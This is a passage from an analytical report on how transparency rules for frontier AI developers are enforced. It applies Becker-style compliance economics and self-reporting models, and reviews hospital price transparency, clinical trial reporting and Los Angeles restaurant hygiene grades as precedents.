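# Enforcing transparency rules for AI: capacity, incentives and compliance

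## What transparency rules ask, and when breaking them pays

A transparency rule is a legal duty to publish information or give it to an authority. Such rules require food companies to print nutrition tables, listed companies to file accounts and factories to report the toxic chemicals they release. The European Union's AI Act and several American state laws now require AI companies to publish or report information about their models, such as how they test for severe risks or what data they trained on, but leave many decisions about the models to the companies. Whether such a rule changes what a company does depends on who reads and checks the information, and on what the company would lose by withholding it.

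An accountability rule requires a company to let outsiders check its conduct, or to answer to them for it. The usual example is a yearly independent audit. Some legal scholars keep "transparency" for openness about government and "disclosure" for duties on private business, while others, as *Targeted Transparency* (2022) notes, use the words interchangeably. The distinction between transparency and accountability matters more for enforcement, because a company can satisfy a transparency rule with a document it wrote itself, while an accountability rule involves an outsider who may disagree with that document.

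A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. California's law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies disclose much of their safety information in two kinds of document. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A model report, also called a system card, model card or transparency report, comes out with a new model and describes its uses, its limits and the safety tests that the developer ran. The framework covers all of a company's models, so outsiders can compare the plans in it with what the company reports doing for a particular model.

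### From a published fact to a changed decision

The best-known account of how disclosure changes conduct is Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil's work on what they call targeted transparency. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) distinguishes it from freedom-of-information laws, which open government files as an end in itself. Under a targeted rule, the government compels companies or agencies to disclose facts in a standard format to reduce a particular risk or improve a particular service. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) also contrasts disclosure rules with ordinary regulation. A safety standard specifies whether a company must change, when, and sometimes how, whereas a disclosure rule leaves those decisions to the company, so the pressure to change has to come from people who respond to the information.

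Fung and colleagues' "action cycle" has six steps: a rule compels disclosure, new information appears, users weigh it, users act differently, the company notices, and the company responds. In short, the rule relies on a chain of four links: someone publishes the information, the information is true, somebody uses it, and the company changes what it does. The six steps do not include truth. Fung and colleagues assume the information is accurate and concentrate on explaining use, which they think depends on whether the facts reach people at a time and place, and in a form, that fit how they already make decisions. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) extends that condition to the company, whose routine decisions must also take users' reactions into account.

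Public reporting of medical errors in the US failed at several steps at once. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine reported that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. It recommended public reporting. According to Fung and colleagues, the state reporting systems had proved ineffective by 2004. Few people are present when an error happens, so hardly anyone could tell whether a hospital had reported all of its errors. Distinguishing an error from an unavoidable bad outcome took investigation and expert judgement. Most patients ignored the hospital report cards that did exist and listened to their doctors, families and friends. An AI developer's internal safety tests resemble the hospital case more than the cereal box, because few outsiders see them and interpreting them takes expertise.

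A transparency rule can change people's behaviour without achieving its aim. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. A shopper who reads the label might switch to a cookie with fewer calories but a lot of saturated fat, which does not lower her risk of heart disease. Fung and colleagues would say that the label has effects but is not effective. Companies can also respond to a rule without serving its purpose. When American manufacturers had to disclose toxic releases, they cut the total, but some may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more poisonous chemicals, and others changed only their methods of estimation. Proxy compliance means improving the required paperwork without reducing the risk it describes.

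More encouragingly, companies often change their behaviour before anyone reads what they disclose. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures were published, and food companies introduced healthier products well before the labels appeared. Managers were guessing how customers, neighbours or investors would react. So a disclosure rule can work even if very few people read the information, as long as the company expects some readers and fears their reaction. Such successes are far from the norm, though. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen American and international policies in *Full Disclosure* and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

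Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, sort the failures of AI disclosure into three gaps, which fit the chain well. A specification gap means that the rule requires the wrong information, so a company can publish everything required, honestly, and still not give users what they need. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs a way to look it up, but the laws that Shen and colleagues reviewed require only general descriptions of the data. An enforcement gap concerns publication and truth, and means that the information is missing or false and nobody corrects it. An impact gap comes later in the chain, when nobody uses the information or the company does not respond to the people who do.

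Food labels are the favourite model for AI disclosure, but they have often been inaccurate. Shen and colleagues report that when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random in 1994, 48% of them misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nonetheless stopped using random sampling to check labels. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained two court injunctions against misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. Both agencies had many scientists, and laboratories can test food. Claims about AI are harder to check, because someone with access only to a finished model can rarely confirm even a simple statement about its training data.

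### The price of silence

All of this assumes that the company publishes something. It may prefer not to, and the economist Gary Becker supplied the standard way to think about that choice in *Crime and Punishment*, an article of 1968 that the National Bureau of Economic Research reprinted in 1974. Becker supposes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else and face different costs and benefits. He writes the expected utility of an offence as

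$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

where *Y* is the gain from the offence, *p* the chance of conviction, *f* the money value of the punishment and *U* the person's valuation of money. For a company that withholds information, the gain is whatever disclosure would have cost it. That cost has two parts: *c*, the expense of preparing the disclosure, and *L*, the liability or competitive loss that the disclosure brings. The punishment also has two parts: *F*, the fine, and *R*, the other losses if the company is caught, such as lost customers or a damaged reputation. If the company cares only about average outcomes (economists call this risk neutrality), Becker's expression shrinks to *Y* minus *pf*, and withholding pays when

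$$c + L > p(F + R)$$

*L* is the term lawmakers most easily forget. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest account of training data can give evidence to people who want to sue under copyright or privacy law. A developer may then rationally break the disclosure rule, because the penalty for not disclosing is smaller than the liability that honest disclosure would create.

A hypothetical company would spend $0.5 million preparing a disclosure and lose $4 million as a result of it, so disclosing costs $4.5 million for certain. If the company withholds the information, it has a 0.2 chance of being caught, which would bring a $1 million fine and $5 million in other losses. Withholding therefore costs 0.2 times $6 million, or $1.2 million on average, so the company withholds. It would comply if the chance of being caught rose above 0.75, or if the fine rose above $17.5 million with the chance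 unchanged.

These two thresholds differ so much because a higher fine raises only part of the expected penalty, which has to grow 3.75-fold, from 1.2 to 4.5. Better detection multiplies both the fine and the reputational loss, so 3.75 times the detection is enough. A higher fine leaves the reputational loss unchanged, so the fine has to grow 17.5-fold to have the same effect. Becker noted that a government can save money by catching few offenders and punishing them harshly, since police and courts are expensive and a larger fine costs little more to collect than a small one. That saving is smaller than it looks when a company mainly fears embarrassment, and a statute that caps the fine may rule it out altogether.

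An enforcer has two other ways to make compliance more attractive. It can lower *L*, the company's losses from disclosure, by letting the company give the same information to an authority in confidence. If *L* fell below 0.7, the company would comply with no change in the penalties. The enforcer can also order publication after it catches the company. Under the formula as written, a company that is caught pays the penalty but doesn't have to publish. If it must also publish, being caught costs a further 4.5, the average cost of withholding rises to 2.1, and the detection rate needed for compliance falls from 0.75 to about 0.43. A power to compel the information can therefore do more for compliance than a fairly large increase in the fine.

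The company can also publish something useless, an option the inequality leaves out. Suppose a vague summary costs 0.5 to prepare, gives plaintiffs nothing to use, and has a 0.05 chance of being proved inadequate. Its average cost is 0.5 plus 0.3, or 0.8, which is less than the cost of publishing nothing or of disclosing candidly. A rule that punishes only a missing document will mostly produce documents, whether or not they are informative. Shen and colleagues expect developers to publish useless summaries, with phrases such as "publicly available online content" or lists of thousands of sources in no useful order. Food companies have done something similar with allergens. After labels had to declare sesame, more products listed it, because declaring too much is less risky for a company than declaring too little.

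Enforcement capacity, meaning an enforcer's legal powers, staff, expertise and political backing, sets much of *p* and determines whether *F* applies in practice or only in theory. *p* also depends on how the rule is drafted. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's audit rule for hiring software, uses the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company is breaking the rule or is outside its scope. In those cases, *p* is close to zero.

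The formula omits several influences on compliance. Becker's own function for the number of offences included a catch-all variable that covered willingness to break the law, which education might reduce. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) lists further complications, including errors by the authorities, offenders who misjudge the probability or size of the penalty, social norms, and conflicts between a principal and an agent. Several of these matter for AI companies. Many firms obey disclosure rules out of habit, because they have a compliance department whose job is to file. Others break the rules by mistake because they never learned that they applied. Liability falls on the company rather than on the engineer who would have to write the document, and a lawyer who advises against writing it does not bear the risk to the public. *L* can also be negative,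 because some companies gain a competitive advantage from disclosure, which Weil and colleagues observe strengthens disclosure policies. The inequality is best read as a test of whether the law alone gives companies enough reason to comply. If a rule fails that test, compliance depends on other motives, such as goodwill.

### Reporting against oneself

Companies have less incentive to file incident reports, because doing so reveals their own failures. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extends Becker's model to this case. An offender who reports pays a sanction *r*. One who stays silent faces an examination with probability *p* and, if caught, pays a larger sanction *s*. The offender reports only if *r* is no greater than *p* times *s*. If the total loss on discovery is 6 and the chance of discovery is 0.2, the sanction for reporting can be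 at most 1.2, a discount of 80%.

Kaplow and Shavell show that such leniency need not weaken deterrence, because someone deciding whether to commit the harmful act expects to lose 1.2 either way. It reduces the authority's workload and costs, since the authority no longer has to examine those who have come forward. The authority must still examine the others, because if *p* falls to zero, the sanction for reporting must also fall to zero, leaving no deterrent.

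In practice, many offenders do not report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell give three explanations: the discount for reporting is too small, which they thought was often the case; some people underestimate the risk or do not know that they have broken a rule; and some know that they are unusually unlikely to be caught. The third explanation probably applies fairly strongly to a developer whose failure happened inside its own systems.

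Their model also assumes that *r* is all a violator loses by reporting itself. An AI company's report may also lead to lawsuits or frighten customers, and those losses should be added to *r*. If they come to 4, as they did when the invented company disclosed, even a complete amnesty won't make reporting worthwhile, because 4 is still more than 1.2. Confidential reporting reduces those losses, but it also withholds the report from the customers, journalists and rivals whose reactions make targeted transparency work. A legislature that wants both candour and publicity therefore has to decide which information companies report confidentially and which they publish.

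### Escalation, and who pushes for it

So far the penalty has been fixed, but real enforcers deal with the same companies repeatedly and can adjust. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that enforcers start with persuasion and become harsher only if it fails. They pictured this as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with conversation and appeals to social responsibility. Warnings and penalties lie above it, and coercion is at the top as the last resort. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement. Much of its appeal is that it uses the norms that Becker's calculation leaves out. An enforcer that starts with a fine may antagonise a company that would have complied if asked.

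The penalties at the top of the pyramid still have to be severe, as the invented company shows. Once an enforcer has noticed the company, a penalty for continued silence is almost certain. But if the bad publicity has already happened, the company risks only the fine of 1, and silence remains cheaper than a disclosure that costs 4.5. Persuasion works on this company only if it believes that a later step will cost it more than 4.5. An agency whose only sanction is a modest fine has no later step to threaten. Braithwaite, on his own page on *Responsive Regulation*, acknowledges that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, and suggests that they escalate through networks of other actors. A state attorney general with a handful of technical staff may need to do the same against one of the richest companies in the world.

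Whether an enforcer escalates at all is partly a political question. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, sorted policies by how widely their costs and benefits are spread. He thought rules with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits were hard to pass, usually needing a political entrepreneur and often a scandal. Transparency rules for frontier developers mostly fit this description. If full disclosure costs one company 4.5 million dollars and is worth one dollar to each of ten million people, the public gains more than twice what the company loses, but only the company has enough at stake to hire a lawyer.

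The history of disclosure law fits this pattern. Fung and colleagues trace American food labelling to the Food and Drug Act of 1906, which followed exposés of filthy meatpacking plants, and company reporting to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which followed the stock market crash. Both systems grew considerably afterwards. Others decay because public attention moves on while the regulated companies keep attending meetings about definitions and budgets. The evidence that Weil and colleagues review suggests that a rule is better protected when a constituency forms around it, including companies that profit from it. Ayres and Braithwaite argued for a similar remedy, which was to give public interest groups more power in regulation. Some AI rules also have better prospects than Stigler's logic implies, because not all their beneficiaries are diffuse. Copyright owners have large individual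 stakes in knowing what developers trained on, and they already employ lawyers.

### Does anybody read it?

Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, make the most sweeping objection. They argue that mandated disclosure fails as a general method. As Shen and colleagues summarise their case, most people find the mass of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful. Home loans and privacy policies are standard examples. An American borrower may face 50 different disclosure forms, and the forms have not curbed predatory lending. Better drafting helps only so much if people have little time and many decisions to make, and each new form competes with the others for their attention. For a lawmaker, meanwhile, one more disclosure duty is easy to add and looks like action. Shen and colleagues add that people may also lack choice. If every good model learned from copyrighted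 text, a customer who objects has no good alternative.

This case seems close to decisive against relying on ordinary consumers to read AI disclosures, since hardly anyone will study a safety framework before using a chatbot. It is weaker against disclosure in general, because its test is too narrow. Richard Craswell's reply, *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, distinguishes static disclosures, which should help buyers choose better among the products on sale, from dynamic ones, which should give sellers a reason to improve the products. A survey that finds confused readers is strong evidence against a disclosure meant to help buyers choose, but it reveals little about whether sellers will improve their products. For example, the manufacturers who promised to cut toxic pollution before the figures came out were responding to a disclosure that no member of the public had yet read.

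A dynamic disclosure still needs a competent reader. Shen and colleagues want rules designed for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofit groups, who can turn a technical document into something other people act on. Environmental groups did this with data on toxic releases by ranking factories and making the ranking searchable by postcode. Competitors can also read disclosures, and they have money and expertise. American law gives consumers no federal right to sue over food labels, but it lets competitors sue over deceptive claims that harm them. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, used that right to sue Coca-Cola over Coca-Cola's claims about pomegranate juice. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own claims that its juice prevented disease. Competitors challenge falsehoods that cost them sales, but they have little reason to expose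 a practice they share. If all frontier developers skimp on the same safety test, none of them gains by saying so.

That makes the government an important reader of disclosures. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, argued in *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) that all kinds of regulators will enforce the law more easily if they get more information about AI systems. A disclosure can then matter even if no consumer uses it, because it can be evidence in a case under another statute. The same document quotes a 2023 Brookings analysis saying that many American agencies lacked the authority to make companies keep their data, code and models, the authority to subpoena that material, the technical skill to audit it, and the legal power to set rules for its use. A decade earlier, Weil and colleagues had advised governments to look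 for a tool other than disclosure where no agreed measures exist, where nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or where the agency lacks the capacity to oversee disclosure. Frontier AI comes close to meeting all three conditions.

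## Three older disclosure laws: hospital prices, clinical trials, restaurant grades

American hospitals have had to publish their prices since 1 January 2021. In 2022 the government raised the fine for not doing so by much more for some hospitals than for others, so the rule is a good test of how much the size of a fine matters. The duty to post clinical trial results and the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows are older, and they raise the separate questions of who notices a missing document and whether disclosure made anybody healthier.

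### Hospital prices

The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, requires hospitals to disclose their prices. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, enforces the requirement. GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, describes its two parts. Each hospital must post a machine-readable file with five kinds of price for everything it provides, including the price it negotiated with each health plan. It must also show patients the prices of at least 300 services that they can schedule in advance, such as a colonoscopy, or offer an online tool that estimates them. Hospitals used to treat the negotiated prices as trade secrets. An insurer that learns that a rival pays less for the same knee operation can demand the lower price, so disclosure can lose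 a hospital money.

In 2021 the fine was $300 a day for every hospital, or $109,500 a year. From 1 January 2022 it was $10 per bed per day, with a minimum of $300 a day and a maximum of $5,500. The fine therefore did not increase for hospitals with 30 beds or fewer, while those with 550 or more could be fined up to just over $2 million a year.

Kong and Ji (2023), in *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*, used that schedule as a natural experiment. They checked the websites of 4,377 acute care hospitals in December 2021 and December 2022, and counted a hospital as compliant if it had posted a file with privately negotiated prices for individual services. Compliance rose from 70.4% to 87.7%. Improvement rose with bed count between 30 and 550 beds, the only range in which the fine varied with size, and was flat outside it. If larger hospitals had improved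 faster for reasons unrelated to the fine, such as better computer systems, improvement should have kept growing with size across the whole range. The evidence at the upper end is weak, however, because only 186 hospitals had more than 550 beds. Bed count in the middle range also did not predict compliance in 2021, when every hospital faced the same fine.

The larger fine seems to have had a small effect. An extra $500,000 a year was associated with a rise in compliance of 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.2). The average maximum fine rose by about $400,000, so Kong and Ji attribute 13% of the year's 17-point improvement, or a little over 2 points, to the increase. A version of their estimate that also controls for bed count implies about 4 points, or close to a quarter. Most of the improvement would have happened anyway, since their main regression implies that hospitals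 whose fine did not change still improved by about 15 points.

Enforcement may still have mattered. The method compares hospitals that faced different increases, so it cannot detect anything that affected all of them at once. In June 2022 CMS imposed the first fines under the rule, on two hospitals in one hospital system, totaling $1.2 million according to Kong and Ji. The managers of a 25-bed hospital could have read about those fines and concluded that CMS was serious, even though their own maximum fine had not changed. They had also had another year to assemble the file. This evidence is not enough to determine how much of the remaining 15 points came from fear, publicity or practice.

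The hospitals that posted nothing in either year were smaller than the consistent compliers, with 86 beds on average against 153, and half as likely to belong to a larger system. The new fine was also a bigger share of their revenue, 0.77% against 0.46%. Kong and Ji doubt that these hospitals lacked the resources, since they had had two years to comply and 82% of hospitals with 30 beds or fewer had done so. They suspect financial or strategic reasons instead. That is probably right for some, but a larger fine does not help a small independent hospital that has no head office to prepare its file.

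CMS has rarely had to fine a hospital. According to GAO, it reviewed 1,746 hospitals from 2021 to 2023, started enforcement against 1,287 of them and fined 14, for a little over $4 million in all. As in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the response escalates. CMS normally sends a warning that gives the hospital 90 days to fix the problem, then demands a corrective action plan, and fines only the hospitals that fail to produce or follow one. So a hospital that means to publish eventually can wait for the warning and pay nothing. The fine matters to hospitals that would prefer never to publish, and some apparently exist. AHIP's *ICYMI* (2024), a post by the health insurers' lobby, quotes a report in the trade magazine Modern Healthcare that some hospitals would rather pay than comply. The lobby is not neutral, since insurers negotiate these prices with hospitals. But paying would be rational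 for a large hospital that gains more than $2 million a year by keeping its prices secret.

Added enforcement capacity helped CMS open more cases and close them faster. CMS started 851 of its 1,287 cases in 2023, after it hired a contractor and installed a new tracking system. Cases that began in 2021 took 357 days to close on average, and those that began in 2023 took 153. The 2023 average is somewhat too low because it leaves out cases that were still open in May 2024. CMS found its targets mainly through public complaints, and the public seems to complain more about large hospitals. Hospitals with 300 or more beds made up 14% of those under the rule and 31% of the enforcement cases.

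The share of hospitals that comply depends heavily on what counts as compliance. HHS OIG's *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, an audit by the inspector general of CMS's parent department, tested a random sample of 100 hospitals against both parts of the duty. The auditors checked the websites between 17 January and 14 March 2023, according to the health care research firm Advisory Board (2024), starting only weeks after Kong and Ji finished. They found that 37 of the hospitals were breaking the rule and estimated that 46% of the 5,879 hospitals subject to it were doing so. The estimate is higher than 37% because the sample was stratified, so some hospitals in it represented many more hospitals than others.

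| Who counted | When | What a hospital had to do | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS officials, cited by GAO | February 2021 | Meet both parts of the duty in full | 27% |
| Kong and Ji | December 2021 | Post a file with negotiated prices | 70.4% |
| CMS officials, cited by GAO | November 2022 | Meet both parts of the duty in full | 70% |
| Kong and Ji | December 2022 | Post a file with negotiated prices | 87.7% |
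| HHS OIG | January to March 2023 | Meet both parts of the duty in full | about 54% |

Kong and Ji applied the most lenient test. The gap between the CMS officials' 70% and the auditors' 54% is harder to explain, because both applied the whole rule. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of roughly ten points, and the CMS officials were assessing their own programme. Every count is also affected by the fact that confirming a file is missing, unlike confirming it exists, means searching an entire website. Kong and Ji think hospitals have an incentive to exploit this by "quasi-complying", which means posting prices where few people will find them, since this may still prevent a fine. One data user told GAO that some hospitals required a password to download the file.

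The contents of the files are a bigger problem. About a third of the enforcement cases that CMS had closed by May 2024 concerned hospitals with no file at all, but more than 40% concerned hospitals whose file lacked some of the five kinds of price. The most common omission was the prices negotiated with particular health plans, which hospitals have the most reason to hide. Users also complained to GAO about blank cells and knee replacements listed at over $1 million. CMS did not routinely check whether the prices were complete or accurate, and it had never fined a hospital for wrong or incomplete data. Its officials said they lacked the resources. The inspector general likewise attributed the poor compliance to a shortage of staff for reviews, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive.

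CMS tightened the rule in 2024. Hospitals must now use a standard template, link to the file from the bottom of their home page and affirm that the data are accurate and complete. But an affirmation is easy to sign, and GAO wanted CMS to find out how good the data were. If the data proved poor, CMS could check random samples, as it already does with hospitals' quality data. It could also compare each hospital's figures with the prices that insurers must publish under a separate rule. The comparison is the more attractive option because a hospital and an insurer that bargained against each other would each have to report the same number.

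There is little evidence that prices have moved. GAO heard anecdotes of health plans that used the data to bargain for lower rates, but many of the people it interviewed said poor files had prevented systematic use. Those interviews took place before the 2024 changes, so use may have grown since. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the economic effects of laws, predicted in 2022 that price transparency would reduce prices only by a "very small" amount, because high prices come mostly from the market power of hospitals and doctors. An insurer that cannot do without a hospital has to pay its prices even if it knows it is overpaying.

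In *Public Awareness and Use of Price Transparency*, a survey of about 5,000 Americans, fewer than 20% said they had looked up the price of a medical service before a visit, although 78% wanted stronger penalties for hospitals that had not released their prices. These findings can be consistent because an insured patient often pays the same fixed sum whatever the hospital charges, so she gains nothing by looking up the price but may still resent the secrecy.

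### Clinical trial results

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, a 2007 American law, requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, sponsors must do this within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the final data for the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration can fine sponsors that do not report. A company whose drug failed has an obvious reason not to report, and its silence harms doctors and patients who go on using the drug. Goldacre (2015) wrote in *How to Get All Trials Reported* that doctors, researchers and patients were routinely denied the methods and results of trials.

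The registry lets outsiders see when a trial's summary of results is overdue, an advantage that readers of hospital price files lacked. A registered trial has an entry with a completion date before it has any results, so anyone can count the days since that date. Researchers have built online trackers that do this automatically.

Visibility alone has not been enough to get trial results reported. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covered thirty British universities with large research grants. By October 2020, 1,468 of their trials on the American registry, about 90% of those in the study, had passed the study's deadline of 395 days without posting results there. Results that did appear took 981 days on average. By the tracker's count, the American law covered only four of the overdue trials, so almost all of these universities were breaking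 a norm rather than a law. The World Health Organization had declared in 2015 that all trials should make their methods and results available, and Goldacre hoped that critics could now point to an unambiguous standard. Five years later, 26 of the British trials, or 1.6%, met the organisation's best practice.

Even the figure of four was doubtful, and the true number of violations was probably much higher. In February 2020, more than twelve years after Congress passed the act, a federal court ruled that the duty to report results also applied to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017. The tracker did not yet reflect that ruling. This is a variant of null compliance, because anyone could see that results were missing, but users of the standard tool could not tell which of the universities that had not reported were breaking the law.

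Academics seem to put journal articles ahead of registry entries, probably because articles advance their careers and registry entries are paperwork. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials at seven universities that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in the registry, but 69% had led to a journal article. The 46% is not a rate of legal compliance, because the study included trials whether or not the law applied to them. Researchers were also slow, reporting results in any form for 58% of the trials within two years and 81% within five. They had registered only 64% of the trials in advance, and nobody can notice missing results from a trial that was never registered.

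These counts measure how often sponsors report, but not how much the threat of a fine contributes. Goldacre put more weight on public audit, with better data and accountability for individuals as well as institutions. In the earlier compliance formula, such an audit would raise the reputational loss from not reporting. The British figures suggest that this loss has to be fairly large to induce reporting, because the information needed to embarrass those universities was already public.

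### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast three evenings of hidden-camera footage from dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but the law had not required anyone to show customers the results. After its next inspection, each restaurant received a card showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, and the bare number for anything lower. The county's 88 incorporated cities could each decide whether to make display compulsory. By the end of 1998 about 80% of restaurants were in places that required it.

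Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined every inspection from 1996 to 1998 with tax records of restaurants' revenue and with California hospital admissions. The average score rose from about 75 to 90, but most of that came from two changes in the scoring method. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to compulsory grade cards. Customers also responded to the cards. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue. Where display became compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants.

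Higher scores might only mean that inspectors had become more generous now that a low grade cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence. In 1998 admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using admissions for other digestive disorders as a second comparison, they estimated that the grade cards had cut food-related admissions by about 20%.

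That finding became very influential. Fung, Graham and Weil made Los Angeles their model case of targeted transparency, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates they could identify. The three researchers had believed the finding themselves. But while designing a randomised trial of grades for Seattle and the surrounding county, they calculated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied too much for them to detect even a 20% effect. They wondered how Los Angeles had produced such a clear result, and re-examined it using longer records.

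The original data on hospital admissions covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended them to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more common than admissions. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged about 1,700 confirmed salmonella cases a year but only 213 admissions. The longer series included one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked in Southern California around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch. Egg producers introduced testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region during the same years that Jin and Leslie had studied. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues reran the original analysis as though the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in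 1998, they found "effects" of about the same size there.

They also found a fault in the regression. The original strategy was to subtract one difference from another:

$$\delta_{\text{grading}} = \delta_{\text{foodborne}} - \delta_{\text{digestive}}$$

Each δ is the change in admissions in Los Angeles (in logarithms) minus the change in the comparison area. The regression allowed separate trends for foodborne and other digestive admissions in Los Angeles, but only a single shared trend in the comparison area. In one comparison area, the rest of Southern California, foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 and other digestive admissions rose by 0.09, almost exactly as in Los Angeles, so the cards appear to have had no effect. The faulty regression replaces both trends with their average, a fall of 0.05. Foodborne admissions in Los Angeles then seem to have fallen by 0.15 more than in the comparison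 area, and other digestive admissions to have risen by 0.14 more. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives an effect of about −0.28, which would mean a quarter fewer admissions. Restoring the missing term changes the estimate to 0.02.

With the missing term added, the model still gives a statistically significant effect of −0.20 for compulsory grades when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of California and the original list of illnesses is used. The estimate loses significance when Ho and colleagues compare Los Angeles only with its southern neighbours, or when they add campylobacter, the other leading foodborne bacterium, to the list. So the dispute is mainly about which part of California to use as a guide to what would have happened in Los Angeles without the cards. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their original conclusion about Los Angeles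 and the rest of the state. But they also reported that the decline was pronounced only relative to central and Northern California, and insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California.

The comparison with other southern counties seems clearly better because the outbreak was regional. It would hide a real benefit if the cards had also made restaurants in those counties cleaner, but Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such spillovers. San Diego is also 120 miles from Los Angeles, which makes spillovers there less likely. Nor would spillovers easily explain why salmonella fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles, which had the cards.

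The cards may still have improved health. In the corrected model with the southern comparison, the estimate for compulsory grades in the original period is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with anything from an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper that sound methods can miss even a substantial effect, because a small number of outbreaks cause most of the admissions.

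Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the finding on scores is now weaker, because the fall in illness was the main evidence that scores had not risen through lenient inspections. The Transparency Policy Project's page on restaurant grades repeats the claim that they reduced illness, but it also mentions Ho's other research, which found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The evidence on customers is stronger. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to earn a second one, though that result also depended on how inspectors scored them.

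### Who notices, and who can punish

In early 1998, customers could infer little from a restaurant window with no grade in it. The owner might have hidden a C, the city might not have made display compulsory, or the inspector might not have visited yet. In the first quarter, about 85% of restaurant-days fell before a restaurant's first graded inspection. By the fourth quarter only 4% did, so a missing grade was more suspicious. Hospital websites remained hard to check for three years, until CMS made every hospital put the same link in the same place. The link costs a hospital almost nothing, and anyone with a list of hospitals can use it to find those that have not posted their prices. This raises the chance of detection without extra inspectors, and CMS could have required the link from the start.

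In Los Angeles, customers imposed most of the penalty for a low grade. For a restaurant with average revenue of about $260,000, a B instead of an A meant losing roughly $13,000 a year, and regulators did not have to open a case. Diners can respond to a grade by choosing another restaurant. Patients with fixed payments save nothing by choosing a cheaper hospital, so the pressure has to come from CMS or from insurers with enough good data to bargain. Hospital compliance rose in 2022 although CMS had fined only two hospitals, which suggests that sanctions can be rare and still work if companies believe they will follow a warning. Doctors and researchers can use clinical trial results, but they have little way to penalize a university that withholds them.

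Los Angeles also differed in that the county wrote the grade cards, so a restaurant could not publish a vague summary or leave out a cockroach problem, whereas a hospital can leave out its negotiated prices. This required the county to send an inspector to each restaurant about twice a year and trust inspectors not to grade leniently. Customers acted on the official grades posted in restaurant windows, but economists still cannot tell whether the grades reduced illness, because illnesses from contaminated eggs were declining at the same time and lowering the same figures.

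## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

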